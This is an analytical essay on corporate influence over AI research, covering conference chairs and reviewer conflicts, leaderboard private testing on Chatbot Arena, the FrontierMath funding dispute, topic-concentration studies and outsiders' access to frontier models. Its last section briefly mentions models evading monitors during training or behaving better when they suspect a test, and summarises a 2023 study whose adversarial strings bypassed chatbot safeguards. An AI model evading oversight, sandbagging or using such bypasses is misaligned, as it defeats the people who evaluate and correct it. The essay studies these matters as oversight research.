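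Neither ICLR nor NeurIPS breaks down its published reviewer numbers by employer. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, and NeurIPS reports that it had 641 ethics reviewers in 2025. Both conferences could easily publish the breakdown, since they already require reviewers to list their employers on OpenReview.

The conferences name their organisers. The table counts those who list a company, including people who also list a university. It uses NeurIPS's *Organizing Committee* pages for 2024 and 2025, and the current lists from NeurIPS (2026) and ICML.

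| Conference | General chairs from companies | Programme chairs from companies |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | 2 of 2 (Google, Microsoft) | 3 of 4 (two from Meta, one from Google DeepMind) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 2 of 2 (Meta, GSK.ai) | 1 of 4 (Google DeepMind) |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 1 of 2 (Google DeepMind) | 1 of 4 (Google DeepMind) |
| ICML 2026 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 (Microsoft, Google) |

GSK.ai belongs to a drug company, so it doesn't compete with the others. NeurIPS also has a senior programme chair, a post held by someone from GSK.ai in 2024 and from a university in the next two years. There are so few posts that the drop in company programme chairs after 2024 could easily be chance.

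Programme chairs also help to set the rules. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that ICML's chairs tightened the limits for 2026 on submitting many small variations of the same work.

Two of ICML's three scientific integrity chairs for 2026 work for OpenAI and Google. Integrity chairs see authors' confidential financial disclosures, so an employee of one AI company may have to decide whether an author's tie to that company or to another one matters.

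At NeurIPS 2026, all four chairs of the evaluations and datasets track list a company as an affiliation: Ant Group, Cohere, GSK and Google DeepMind. The track reviews new benchmarks, and Google's and Cohere's models will presumably compete on some of them.

None of this shows that anyone has misused a position. Organising a conference takes a lot of time, and companies help the field when they let their staff do it. A conference that excluded company researchers would lose many of the people best able to judge the papers.

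### What the conflict rules catch

NeurIPS doesn't let people review papers by their relatives, their PhD supervisors or students, their recent co-authors, or anyone who has been their colleague in the past three years. A professor who works at Google even one day a week can't review a paper by Google staff.

The rules miss conflicts of interest that don't involve a shared employer or a personal relationship. Suppose OpenAI scientists submit a paper. The automatic check could pass a reviewer who left OpenAI four years ago, one who runs a university laboratory on an OpenAI grant, one who works for Anthropic, and a student who hopes to join OpenAI next year. These reviewers could report the conflict privately to the programme chairs, but probably nobody would notice if they didn't. Accepted NeurIPS papers must include a funding disclosure, but reviewers don't have to disclose their funding.

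Excluding colleagues also affects who can review. For example, a subject might have only 20 experts: eight at Google, six at other AI companies and six at universities. If a paper has a Google author, 12 of the 20 can review it, and half of those work for Google's competitors. If the authors are academics with no ties to the group, all 20 can review it, and 14 of them work for companies.

It isn't clear which way commercial rivalry would bias a review. An Anthropic employee reviewing an OpenAI paper might want it to fail, or might like it because both companies approach AI in much the same way. That shared approach may be the bigger problem for academics with unusual ideas, because conflict-of-interest rules can't remove it.

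There is little direct evidence that company ties affect reviews. Aitken and colleagues say that corporate capture led to conflicts of interest in peer review at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in AI, citing a 2022 paper by Young and colleagues. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 30% of the named reviewers of social media papers had company ties, but didn't test whether those reviewers judged company work more kindly.

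Private deals between researchers, which don't require a company's involvement, are better documented. NeurIPS relied less on reviewers' bids for papers in 2025 because it had evidence that some reviewers were acting in bad faith, amid concern about groups who agree to favour one another's papers.

A conference could test for commercial bias without naming anyone. Several people review each paper, so the organisers could compare the scores that company and university reviewers gave the same papers. If company reviewers consistently scored company papers higher than university reviewers did, but did not do so for other papers, that would be good evidence of bias in one group or the other.

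### When reviewers can guess the company

Hiding authors' names seems to make reviewing fairer to people outside famous institutions. At WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin gave each paper two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names roughly doubled the odds that a reviewer would recommend a paper from a top company, which would raise a 25% chance of a recommendation to about 41%. For top universities, the odds rose by about 60%. Two of the three researchers worked for Google.

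An anonymous paper can still reveal where it came from. Only a few companies could plausibly report a training run of 10²⁵ operations, which would take a university department with 64 chips about 12 years. A study of millions of private chatbot conversations must come from a company that runs a chatbot, or from someone it has given access.

A small university experiment could come from hundreds of places, so anonymity hides a little-known university better than it hides Google. Google may therefore keep some of the advantage that anonymous review is supposed to remove.

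Preprints are an even simpler clue to who wrote a paper. NeurIPS allows authors to post them under their own names and tells reviewers not to look for them. In anonymous surveys by Rastogi and colleagues at ICML 2021 and another conference, more than a third of reviewers admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing.

Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers of AI papers identify the company behind a paper from its experiments. At three conferences on software and programming languages in 2016, between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess of an author. Anonymity may also work well for most AI papers and fail mainly for those with the largest experiments.

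Reviewers need anonymity too. In November 2025 a flaw in OpenReview exposed the identities of ICLR's reviewers. ICLR called the incident "an unprecedented attack" on its integrity and warned of harassment and collusion. A student who has criticised a possible future employer's paper has particular reason to worry about such leaks.

### When a reviewer asks for a bigger experiment

Suppose a university team shows that a training method works on a model with one billion parameters, and a reviewer asks for a test on one with eight billion. Training the larger model on a trillion tokens would take the department's 64 chips about three weeks, which is longer than authors usually have to reply to reviews. A company with 10,000 such chips could do it in under four hours.

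The reviewer may have a good reason to ask for results on larger models, because some methods work on small models and fail on large ones. But the company can answer the same day, while the university team can only explain why it can't run the experiment and hope the area chair sympathises.

NeurIPS reminds reviewers on its review form that authors may lack the computing power for large experiments. It also asks area chairs to treat unfashionable subjects fairly and to remember that new approaches can't be expected to beat established ones at first. It is unclear whether reviewers follow this advice, and nobody seems to have counted how often they demand experiments that authors lack the resources to run.

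Language researchers feel some pressure to produce high scores. Aitken and colleagues quote an interview study which concluded that benchmark improvements were the only results "self-justifying to reviewers". They also cite work showing that a team can sometimes get a higher score by using more computing power, for example by trying 100 settings and reporting the best one.

But in the 100 papers that Aitken and colleagues read, academics claimed about as many benchmark records as companies did. So the demand for high scores had not shut academics out, at least in 2022. The sample contains only accepted papers, though, so it can't show how many academics had papers rejected or never submitted any.

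The same papers suggest that reviewers may tolerate secrecy from companies. The conference, EMNLP 2022, had asked reviewers to consider whether others could reproduce a paper's results. Yet 15 of these 100 accepted papers had no public code, and 11 of those 15 had a company author. To show that reviewers were more lenient with companies, we would need to know how many papers without code they rejected, and who wrote them.

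### What sponsors get

NeurIPS listed Amazon and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group in its top tier of exhibitors for the 2025 conference. Another version of its list shows the trading firms Citadel, Jump Trading and Optiver in the same tier. The trading firms want to hire mathematicians and programmers but don't sell AI models, so they have little to gain from influencing which papers are accepted. For its 2024 conference, NeurIPS promised exhibitors "an extraordinary recruiting opportunity".

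Sponsors in the two highest tiers can also apply to hold talks, demonstrations and workshops at the Expo, a two-day part of the conference for work from industry, according to NeurIPS. There were 50 such events in 2025. Sponsors therefore get a chance to present work at a leading conference without submitting a paper to its reviewers. This could lend company work some undeserved prestige, but it doesn't affect which papers the main conference accepts.

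There seems to be no evidence that sponsorship has changed those decisions. Organisers can also refuse the money. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in 2021 after the company's dispute with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

Companies also supply tools, such as Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which ICLR has made available to people submitting papers. Such tools could be most useful to students without experienced colleagues to read their drafts. They could also nudge thousands of authors towards one program's standards for a good paper, although nobody has shown that this happens.

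### Model reports that skip peer review

The most influential documents in AI are often not peer reviewed. A company usually introduces a major model with a technical report and a system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, and posts both on its own website. OpenAI said in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that more than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave. OpenAI chose the experts, decided how to respond to them and wrote the account of what they found.

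A conference chooses its own reviewers, who can recommend rejecting a paper, and NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers. Experts at a company can warn against releasing a model, but the company decides whether to release it and may never publish the warning.

The company's experts have an advantage, however, because they can use the model, whereas conference reviewers normally read the paper and trust its results. Peer review also takes months, by which time the company may have replaced the model.

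Peer review can still improve a model report. In September 2025 *Nature* published a paper on R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. Eight experts reviewed the paper, and in response DeepSeek added technical details and toned down language that made the model sound human. It also told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The reviewers couldn't fully verify that, but they got DeepSeek to answer the question on the record. Other companies could also submit their reports for review after releasing a model, so that review wouldn't delay their products.

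### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Benchmarks act as a second judge, and companies held 91% of the records in the set that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson studied. Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project at Berkeley in 2023, became one of the most influential. Users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns millions of votes into a score for each model. If two models have scores *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected chance that the first wins is:

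1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 organisations. It found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish a score only for the one they released. Meta tested at least 27 versions before launching Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

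Private testing helps a company partly through luck. If a company tests 27 identical models and each score is typically off by about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. If the models differ, the company can also pick the one voters like best, even if it is no better at anything else.

Singh and colleagues tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

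A version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model that was tuned for conversation reached second place on the Arena leaderboard, but Meta released a different version to the public. The public version came 32nd when the Arena tested it.

### Who gets the Arena's data

Companies also get data from the Arena, because those that run their own models there see the questions people ask them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for models from Reka, a start-up.

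To see whether this data was useful, the researchers trained versions of a small model with different amounts of it and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions with answers judged by another AI model. When Arena data made up 70% of the extra training examples, the model won 49.9% of its comparisons, against 23.5% with none. It gained little on other tasks, which suggests that it had learned to give answers that score well on the Arena rather than become more capable in general.

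The Arena also stopped showing many models without announcing it. Singh and colleagues counted 205 such models, while the official list of retired models had 47. Most of the 205 were open-weight or fully open.

### What the Arena's operators replied

Arena disputed much of this. It said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test as many versions as its system had room for, and that large companies simply build more models. It had helped Cohere, where the study's lead researchers worked, test nine unreleased models in 2025.

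Part of the dispute is about definitions. Arena objected that open models' share was 40.9%, not 8.8%. But Singh and colleagues used the 8.8% figure only for models whose data and code are also public. Their estimates for all open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena was right to question the size of the advantage from private testing. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, and their result depends on how much they assumed the versions would differ. They also give two inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's figure, since a score based on 3,000 votes is typically off by about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. New votes after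 release would gradually remove this error.

But new votes can't remove the advantage a company gets from choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters. Arena sees this choice as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That argument is reasonable if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality, but weaker if voters reward a chatty style.

Arena also correctly pointed out that the scores of the two identical models were within the margin of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can test twice and publish only the better score gains from this kind of error.

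In its reply, Arena did not release the unpublished scores. The programmer Simon Willison complained that hiding them rewards companies for gaming the system and obscures how well they are really doing. Arena promised to state openly that everyone may test several versions, and to list the models it retires. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would also mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time.

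Both sides had a commercial interest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, although researchers from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and other institutions also worked on the paper. The Arena's founders turned it into a company in 2025, raised $100 million and later began selling evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2025. The published abstract says "one provider" tested 27 versions, whereas the preprint named Meta.

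### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch kept nearly all the problems private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

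The disclosure attracted little attention until January 2025, when an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, along with their solutions. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six mathematicians who had made significant contributions didn't know that OpenAI would have access that its competitors lacked. Most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

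Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. But a company can benefit from a private benchmark without training on it, for example by trying ten versions of a model and releasing the one with the highest score.

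Epoch then published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. If an OpenAI model did much better on the other problems than on these, that would suggest OpenAI had used the answers. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37% on 50 of them.

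In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. The lower score didn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had used more computing power for its 25% result, the public model was a different version, and Epoch had updated the problem set. OpenAI's announcement had also included a lower score close to Epoch's, but most people remembered the 25%.

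## Which questions get studied, and which are neglected?

Companies may have more influence when researchers choose their questions than when the work is reviewed or benchmarked, because nobody needs to distort a result if the awkward question is never asked. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) assumes that company ties mostly work this way, with scientists steering their research, knowingly or not, towards what companies value. This is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of the papers that were never written.

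### What makes a topic neglected

Whether a topic looks neglected depends on what it is compared with. Suppose language researchers publish 200 papers a year on a language with 5 million speakers and 20 on a language with 50 million. The more widely spoken language gets a tenth as many papers, and a hundredth as many per speaker. But if it had only two papers a year a decade ago, it is also one of the fastest-growing topics in the field.

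None of this shows that companies are to blame. If companies wrote a quarter of the papers on each language, they would be neglecting the larger language as much as other researchers do. To find out whether companies neglect a topic more than other researchers do, we need to compare the share of its work that each group devotes to it.

Even then, a low count may be harmless. Some questions need only a few good papers, and others belong to another field. Lawyers, for example, mostly write about copyright in law journals, which a search of AI papers could easily miss. A company may also study a topic thoroughly and publish nothing.

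### Safety research at five companies and six universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for generative AI, which produces text or images. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, or at one of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Using keywords and then a language model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight subjects. They divided credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper.

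On these figures, about one in six company papers was on safety and reliability, compared with one in eight university papers.

In safety research, companies concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Universities produced most of the influential work on ethics and bias, such as studies of whether a model treats job applicants differently because of their race. Strauss and colleagues even claim that only academics now pay attention to bias.

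The worry that companies study AI models in the laboratory and neglect what happens once people use them seems to apply to universities too. When Strauss and colleagues had two AI models check the papers on testing, only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with problems after release, with little difference between companies and universities.

They also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords related to eight areas of risk. The last two columns of the table show the counts relative to each group's total output, which was 3,578 papers for the universities and 1,527 for the companies after dividing the credit.

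| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
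| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies clearly lagged in medicine, misinformation and finance. But they devoted twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy, which includes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Customers complain about hallucinations, so a company's interests match the public's here. In the other four subjects, the numbers are too small to conclude much about the difference.

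Strauss and colleagues stress that only 4% of company papers covered any of these subjects. But only 6% of university papers did, so if the subjects were neglected, universities neglected them almost as much as companies did.

All these counts are rough because they depend on keywords. The medical keywords included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper on the advice chatbots give patients at home. The searches also picked up papers that had little to do with risk, and only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. The counts also leave out companies' system cards.

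### A few company papers with many readers

Companies have more influence over these subjects than their number of papers suggests. Across generative AI, company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

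Company papers also drew more citations in total on some subjects that companies seldom wrote about. Their nine medical papers had 1,239 citations, compared with 880 for the universities' 53. Their six papers on persuasion and similar behaviour had 581, compared with 198 for the universities' 16. Other researchers notice when a company studies a neglected risk, so its decision not to study one may matter more than its small share of the papers suggests.

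These totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. The data omitted one OpenAI paper, on training models to follow instructions, that had about 13,000 citations, compared with 8,127 for Anthropic's entire output.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the gaps. They point out that OpenAI paid more attention in its early work to how people used its models, and later shifted its focus to profitable products and risks to human survival. But they also blame a philosophy that gives priority to unlikely catastrophes, which isn't a commercial motive. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone has good reason to study alignment at a university or charity too, and Strauss and colleagues trace the same ideas to academic centres, including one at Berkeley. So the companies' preference for alignment research doesn't show that profit determined what they studied.

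### Is company research narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, studied all of AI, not only safety. They used a program to find groups of words that tend to appear together in the abstracts of AI preprints posted on arXiv up to August 2020. This gave them more than 550 usable topics.

Klinger and colleagues then measured how varied the research was, using one measure of balance across topics, one of the distance between topics, and one that combined the two. Suppose one laboratory writes 25 papers each on images, logic, teaching and epidemics. A second laboratory that writes 85 papers on one of those topics and five on each of the others covers the same four topics but is less balanced. A third that writes 25 papers on each of four kinds of image recognition is as balanced as the first, but its research is less varied because its topics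 are closer together.

By the measures that include balance, AI research became much more varied after 2012. This variety levelled off from about 2017 and may have begun to decline by 2020.

Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers that had a company author and 1,000 that didn't, using equal numbers because a larger collection usually covers more topics. The company papers were less varied on every measure.

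The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how much each one published. Companies covered a narrower range of topics in eight of the nine simplest versions of this calculation, but the gap was too large to attribute to chance in only two. The paper's table marks all nine results as at least weakly significant, which doesn't match the figures printed beneath them.

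The organisations with the narrowest range of research topics included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. These universities work closely with companies and may have picked up their interests, but they may equally have pursued the same popular topics for their own reasons. The estimates for individual organisations are also very uncertain.

Companies did relatively more work on recommendation systems, online advertising and using chips efficiently. Universities did more on medical scans, healthcare, epidemics, and law and ethics. This only roughly matches what one would expect if companies study what they can sell. Universities also did relatively more on self-driving cars, which companies hoped to sell, and companies did more on inputs designed to fool a model, work that is useful to anyone who relies on a model.

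Companies that each specialise in a few topics can still cover a wide range between them if their topics differ. For companies to narrow the field, other researchers would have to follow them. Klinger and colleagues found that company papers had about twice as many citations as others, even after adjusting for topic and year. This shows that other researchers read the papers, but they may not have changed their own plans as a result. Klinger and colleagues accept that their study can't establish cause, and suggest tracking whether researchers change topics after they start working with a company.

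### What influential papers say they value

Researchers also choose what to care about within a topic. Someone who builds a program to recognise faces can try to make it more accurate, make it cheaper or find out whom it harms. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tried to measure these choices by reading 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through more than 3,500 sentences and noted every quality the papers presented as desirable.

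Nearly all the papers (96%) valued performance, usually meaning a better score than earlier work. Most also valued generalisation, or working well on new data or tasks (89%), and efficiency (84%). None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Only 15% explained, even loosely, how the project would meet a social need, and 68% mentioned no such need.

Only 15% of the papers that emphasized efficiency were concerned with using few resources, although efficiency sounds like something that would help poorer laboratories. Many others presented it as a way to train larger models or use more data. None gave evidence that greater efficiency would help communities with few resources.

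Two of the 100 papers mentioned that the work might do harm. The other 98 included papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in pictures, where the potential for harm is fairly obvious.

Over the same decade, the share of papers with an author or funding from a company rose from 45% to 79%. The share with an author from a large technology company rose from 13% to 47%. Birhane and colleagues say this is consistent with a field whose values concentrate power among those who already have it.

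However, the rise in company ties can't explain why so few papers mention harm. Only two papers in the whole sample did, so researchers were already neglecting the subject in 2008 and 2009, when fewer than half of the sampled papers had a company tie. In 2020, just after the sample ends, NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the wider impact of their work, so later papers probably mention harm more often.

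Company ties might still have changed other values, such as the emphasis on scale. Birhane and colleagues don't report whether company papers and university papers differed, but they published all their notes, so someone else could check. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately well about which values a paper expressed, so identifying them involves a good deal of judgement. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) describes a way to automate similar work on many more papers, but leaves to future work the question of whether values vary with funding.

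### Measuring concentration in 7.2 million papers

A much larger study finds that computer science has become more concentrated since Klinger and colleagues' data ended. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers were spread over the keywords each year.

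Economists mostly use the Gini coefficient to describe inequality of income. It is 0 if every topic gets the same number of papers, and close to 1 if one topic out of many gets nearly all of them. To calculate it, list the *n* topics from the least popular to the most popular, with *x*₁ papers on the first and *x*ₙ on the last. Then:

*G* = 2(1*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + … + *nx*ₙ) ÷ (*n* × total papers) − (*n* + 1) ÷ *n*

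Suppose four topics have 10, 20, 30 and 40 papers. The sum in brackets is 10 + 40 + 90 + 160 = 300, so *G* is 600 ÷ 400 − 5 ÷ 4, or 0.25. If five researchers with one paper each move from the least popular topic to the most popular one, the counts become 5, 20, 30 and 45, and *G* rises to about 0.33.

Lu and colleagues found a similar change. The coefficient was flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, to 0.33 in 2025. AI's share of computer science papers also grew, from 40% to more than 55%, so part of the change comes from computer scientists moving into AI rather than from AI becoming narrower.

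Lu and colleagues' measure includes only keywords that at least one paper used that year, so a new, rarely used keyword makes research look more concentrated. If four topics have 25 papers each, *G* is 0. If two new topics with one paper each are added, *G* rises to 0.31, even though the field now covers more ground. A higher coefficient therefore doesn't always show that researchers have dropped old subjects. This probably doesn't fully explain the rise in the coefficient, since computer science was also growing and adding new terms before 2017 without any such rise.

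Lu and colleagues also tracked the nouns in abstracts, treating each one as an idea. By their estimate, the number of active ideas rose after each big advance and then fell below the level projected from the earlier trend, more sharply after the transformer than after AlexNet. As Popular AI points out, a noun isn't quite an idea. People can describe a new method in old words, or adopt a fashionable word without having a new idea.

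### Would prolific reviewers narrow the field?

Concentration may also make papers harder to judge. Reviewers' average confidence has fallen since 2017 from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5, across 73,089 reviews. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because many newcomers have become reviewers and because papers using AI methods are now sent to people who don't specialise in them. The size of the fall is uncertain, because all the reviews from before 2021 came from ICLR, while many of the later ones came from other conferences.

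Several conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues worry that this gives prolific authors too much power, and they tested the idea in a simulation of 100 scientists. Five of them submit about 20 papers each per round, and the other 95 submit about two each. The five prolific scientists have similar interests, while the others' interests vary more. Three reviewers score each paper, and the highest-scoring quarter are accepted. Scientists then drift towards the subjects of their accepted papers.

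If everyone is equally likely to review, the five prolific scientists make up 5% of the reviewer pool. Under the strongest version of the rule, they would do about a third of the reviewing if papers weren't matched to reviewers by subject. Accepted papers then cluster around the interests of those five.

This result depends heavily on how Lu and colleagues set up their simulation. The simulated reviewers lower a paper's score much more for being far from their own interests than for being outside its author's expertise, which represents poor quality in the simulation. If they cared mainly about quality, the choice of reviewers would matter much less. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration of what could happen rather than a prediction.

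It doesn't obviously favour companies, either. The simulated scientists have no employers, and real researchers at companies publish much less on average than academics do, according to Akcigit and colleagues' figures. A rule that gives power to prolific authors might therefore strengthen large university groups.

### Company influence or a method that works

Lu and colleagues did not record which papers had company authors or funding, so they can't tell whether companies concentrated the field or researchers simply flocked to a method that worked. Computing power, investment and commercial demand all grew during the same years. It is hard to separate the two even in principle, because the transformer came from Google and works best with the large amounts of computing that companies have. (One of the researchers, James Evans, discloses an affiliation with Google.)

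They found the same cycle in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy arrived. Scientists developed this way of imaging frozen molecules largely in universities and public laboratories, so a successful method can apparently concentrate a field even when technology companies aren't leading it.

The best argument for calling this progress is that transformers have done things that rival methods couldn't, and switching to a better tool isn't neglect. Klinger and colleagues concede that some of the variety in academic research may just reflect inertia, or a lack of the skills and equipment needed for newer methods.

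The history of AI gives some reason to protect unfashionable work. Neural networks were a neglected alternative for decades, and backpropagation, the main method of training them, was known long before computers were fast enough for it to be very useful. Universities led the field for most of that time, so academics can neglect an important idea even without commercial influence.

### Fashion and public money

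Researchers seeking credit can crowd a popular topic even without company money. Suppose ten teams must each choose between two problems. The first team to solve the famous problem gets 100 units of credit, the first to solve the obscure one gets 30, and all the teams on a problem have an equal chance of being first. With eight teams on the famous problem, each can expect 12.5 units, and the two on the obscure one can expect 15 each. No team gains by switching, because a ninth team on the famous problem would expect about 11 units and a third team on the obscure one would expect 10. Eight of the ten teams therefore work on the same problem, even if two or three would be enough to solve it.

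Company papers attract more citations, so an ambitious student may follow the companies' topics without taking their money. Disclosure rules would not reveal this kind of influence on what universities study. Klinger and colleagues cite economic models in which researchers crowd into the same topics for similar reasons.

Public funders can make the crowding worse. Governments that want economic growth, or fear falling behind other countries, have reason to back whatever works best today. Officials may also find it hard to tell whether an unusual approach is a neglected good idea or a bad one. Public funders support far more academic papers than companies do, so their preferences could easily influence what academics study more than companies' preferences do.

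There is fairly good evidence that companies choose different topics from universities. Company papers are less varied and cover medicine and misinformation less, and university papers are more novel by at least one measure. There is much less evidence that companies have drawn academics away from other topics. Researchers could test for this by comparing academics who won a first company grant with similar academics who narrowly missed one. If only the winners then moved towards the company's interests, fashion or the success of transformers could not easily explain the change.

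### Work that earns little money

Some research would help many people but earn a company very little. Most AI systems work best in English, as Chesterman and Loy note, and they do badly in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to learn from. Many of these languages have millions of speakers, but if those speakers are poor, advertising and subscriptions won't bring in much money.

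Companies have nevertheless paid for work on these languages. In 2022 Meta released a model that translates between 200 languages, including Luganda and Asturian, and let other researchers download it. Google's charitable arm helped set up the Lacuna Fund, which has paid for collections of text and speech in African languages. Meta's work wasn't purely charitable, since it has users all over the world, but researchers who study these languages can still use the results.

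New antibiotics have a similar problem, because doctors use them sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant. Chesterman and Loy report that scientists had discovered twenty new classes by 1962 but only a handful since, and drug companies came to see the field as commercially unviable. Machine learning has revived it by screening millions of molecules for promising ones, and a team led from MIT announced one of the best-known finds in 2020. But companies also do public-interest research. AlphaFold, which came from a company laboratory, has probably helped more biologists than any university AI project.

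Companies have more reason to avoid research that could cost them money than research that merely earns none. A study showing that people become dependent on a chatbot might lose its maker customers or expose it to lawsuits. Anthropic has published some work of this kind, including evidence that training on people's ratings can teach models to flatter them. But Strauss and colleagues found no paper on addiction or on emotional relationships with chatbots in either the companies' or the universities' research on behaviour. Their data end in March 2025, when people were already suing Character.AI over bots that had allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

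## Can outsiders still check the leading models?

Anyone can test how the leading models behave, within limits that the companies set. Outsiders need a company's help to find out how it trained a model, what the model did before release or how people use it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving that help to a few specialist evaluators, on terms that restrict what the evaluators can publish.

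### What each level of access allows

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Does the chatbot give safe advice to a teenager who asks about extreme diets? | Did a bad answer come from the model or from hidden instructions the company added? |
| Programming interface (API) | Does a dated version of the model rate the same CV lower under a different name? | Were the test questions in the training data? |
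| Downloadable weights | Can someone remove the model's safeguards by retraining it? | How do millions of people use the model? |
| Internal logs and staff | Did the model try to evade its monitors during training? | What happens to people who rely on the product for years? |

Deeper access isn't better for every question. A psychologist who follows 500 teenage users for two years may learn more about them than an evaluator who spends six weeks inside a company.

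The companies with the best closed models don't release the weights, so most outsiders have only the first two levels of access. Open-weight models can sometimes stand in for closed ones. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere used open-weight models to find strings of odd characters that bypassed those models' safeguards. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, but the team could confirm this only by trying them on those products.

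Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model also misses a good deal. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do damage in that time. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than usual. Apollo evaluates models for a living, so it gains if companies accept this argument, but the argument is sound.

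### How researchers can lose access

A company's terms of service usually forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards. A researcher testing those safeguards has to try to bypass them, and the company's software can't easily distinguish the researcher from a criminal typing the same words. The company can then close the researcher's account, perhaps halfway through a study.

In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen, then banned a new account Southen opened. Academics had already faced the same problem with social media companies. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site, saying the way they collected data broke its rules.

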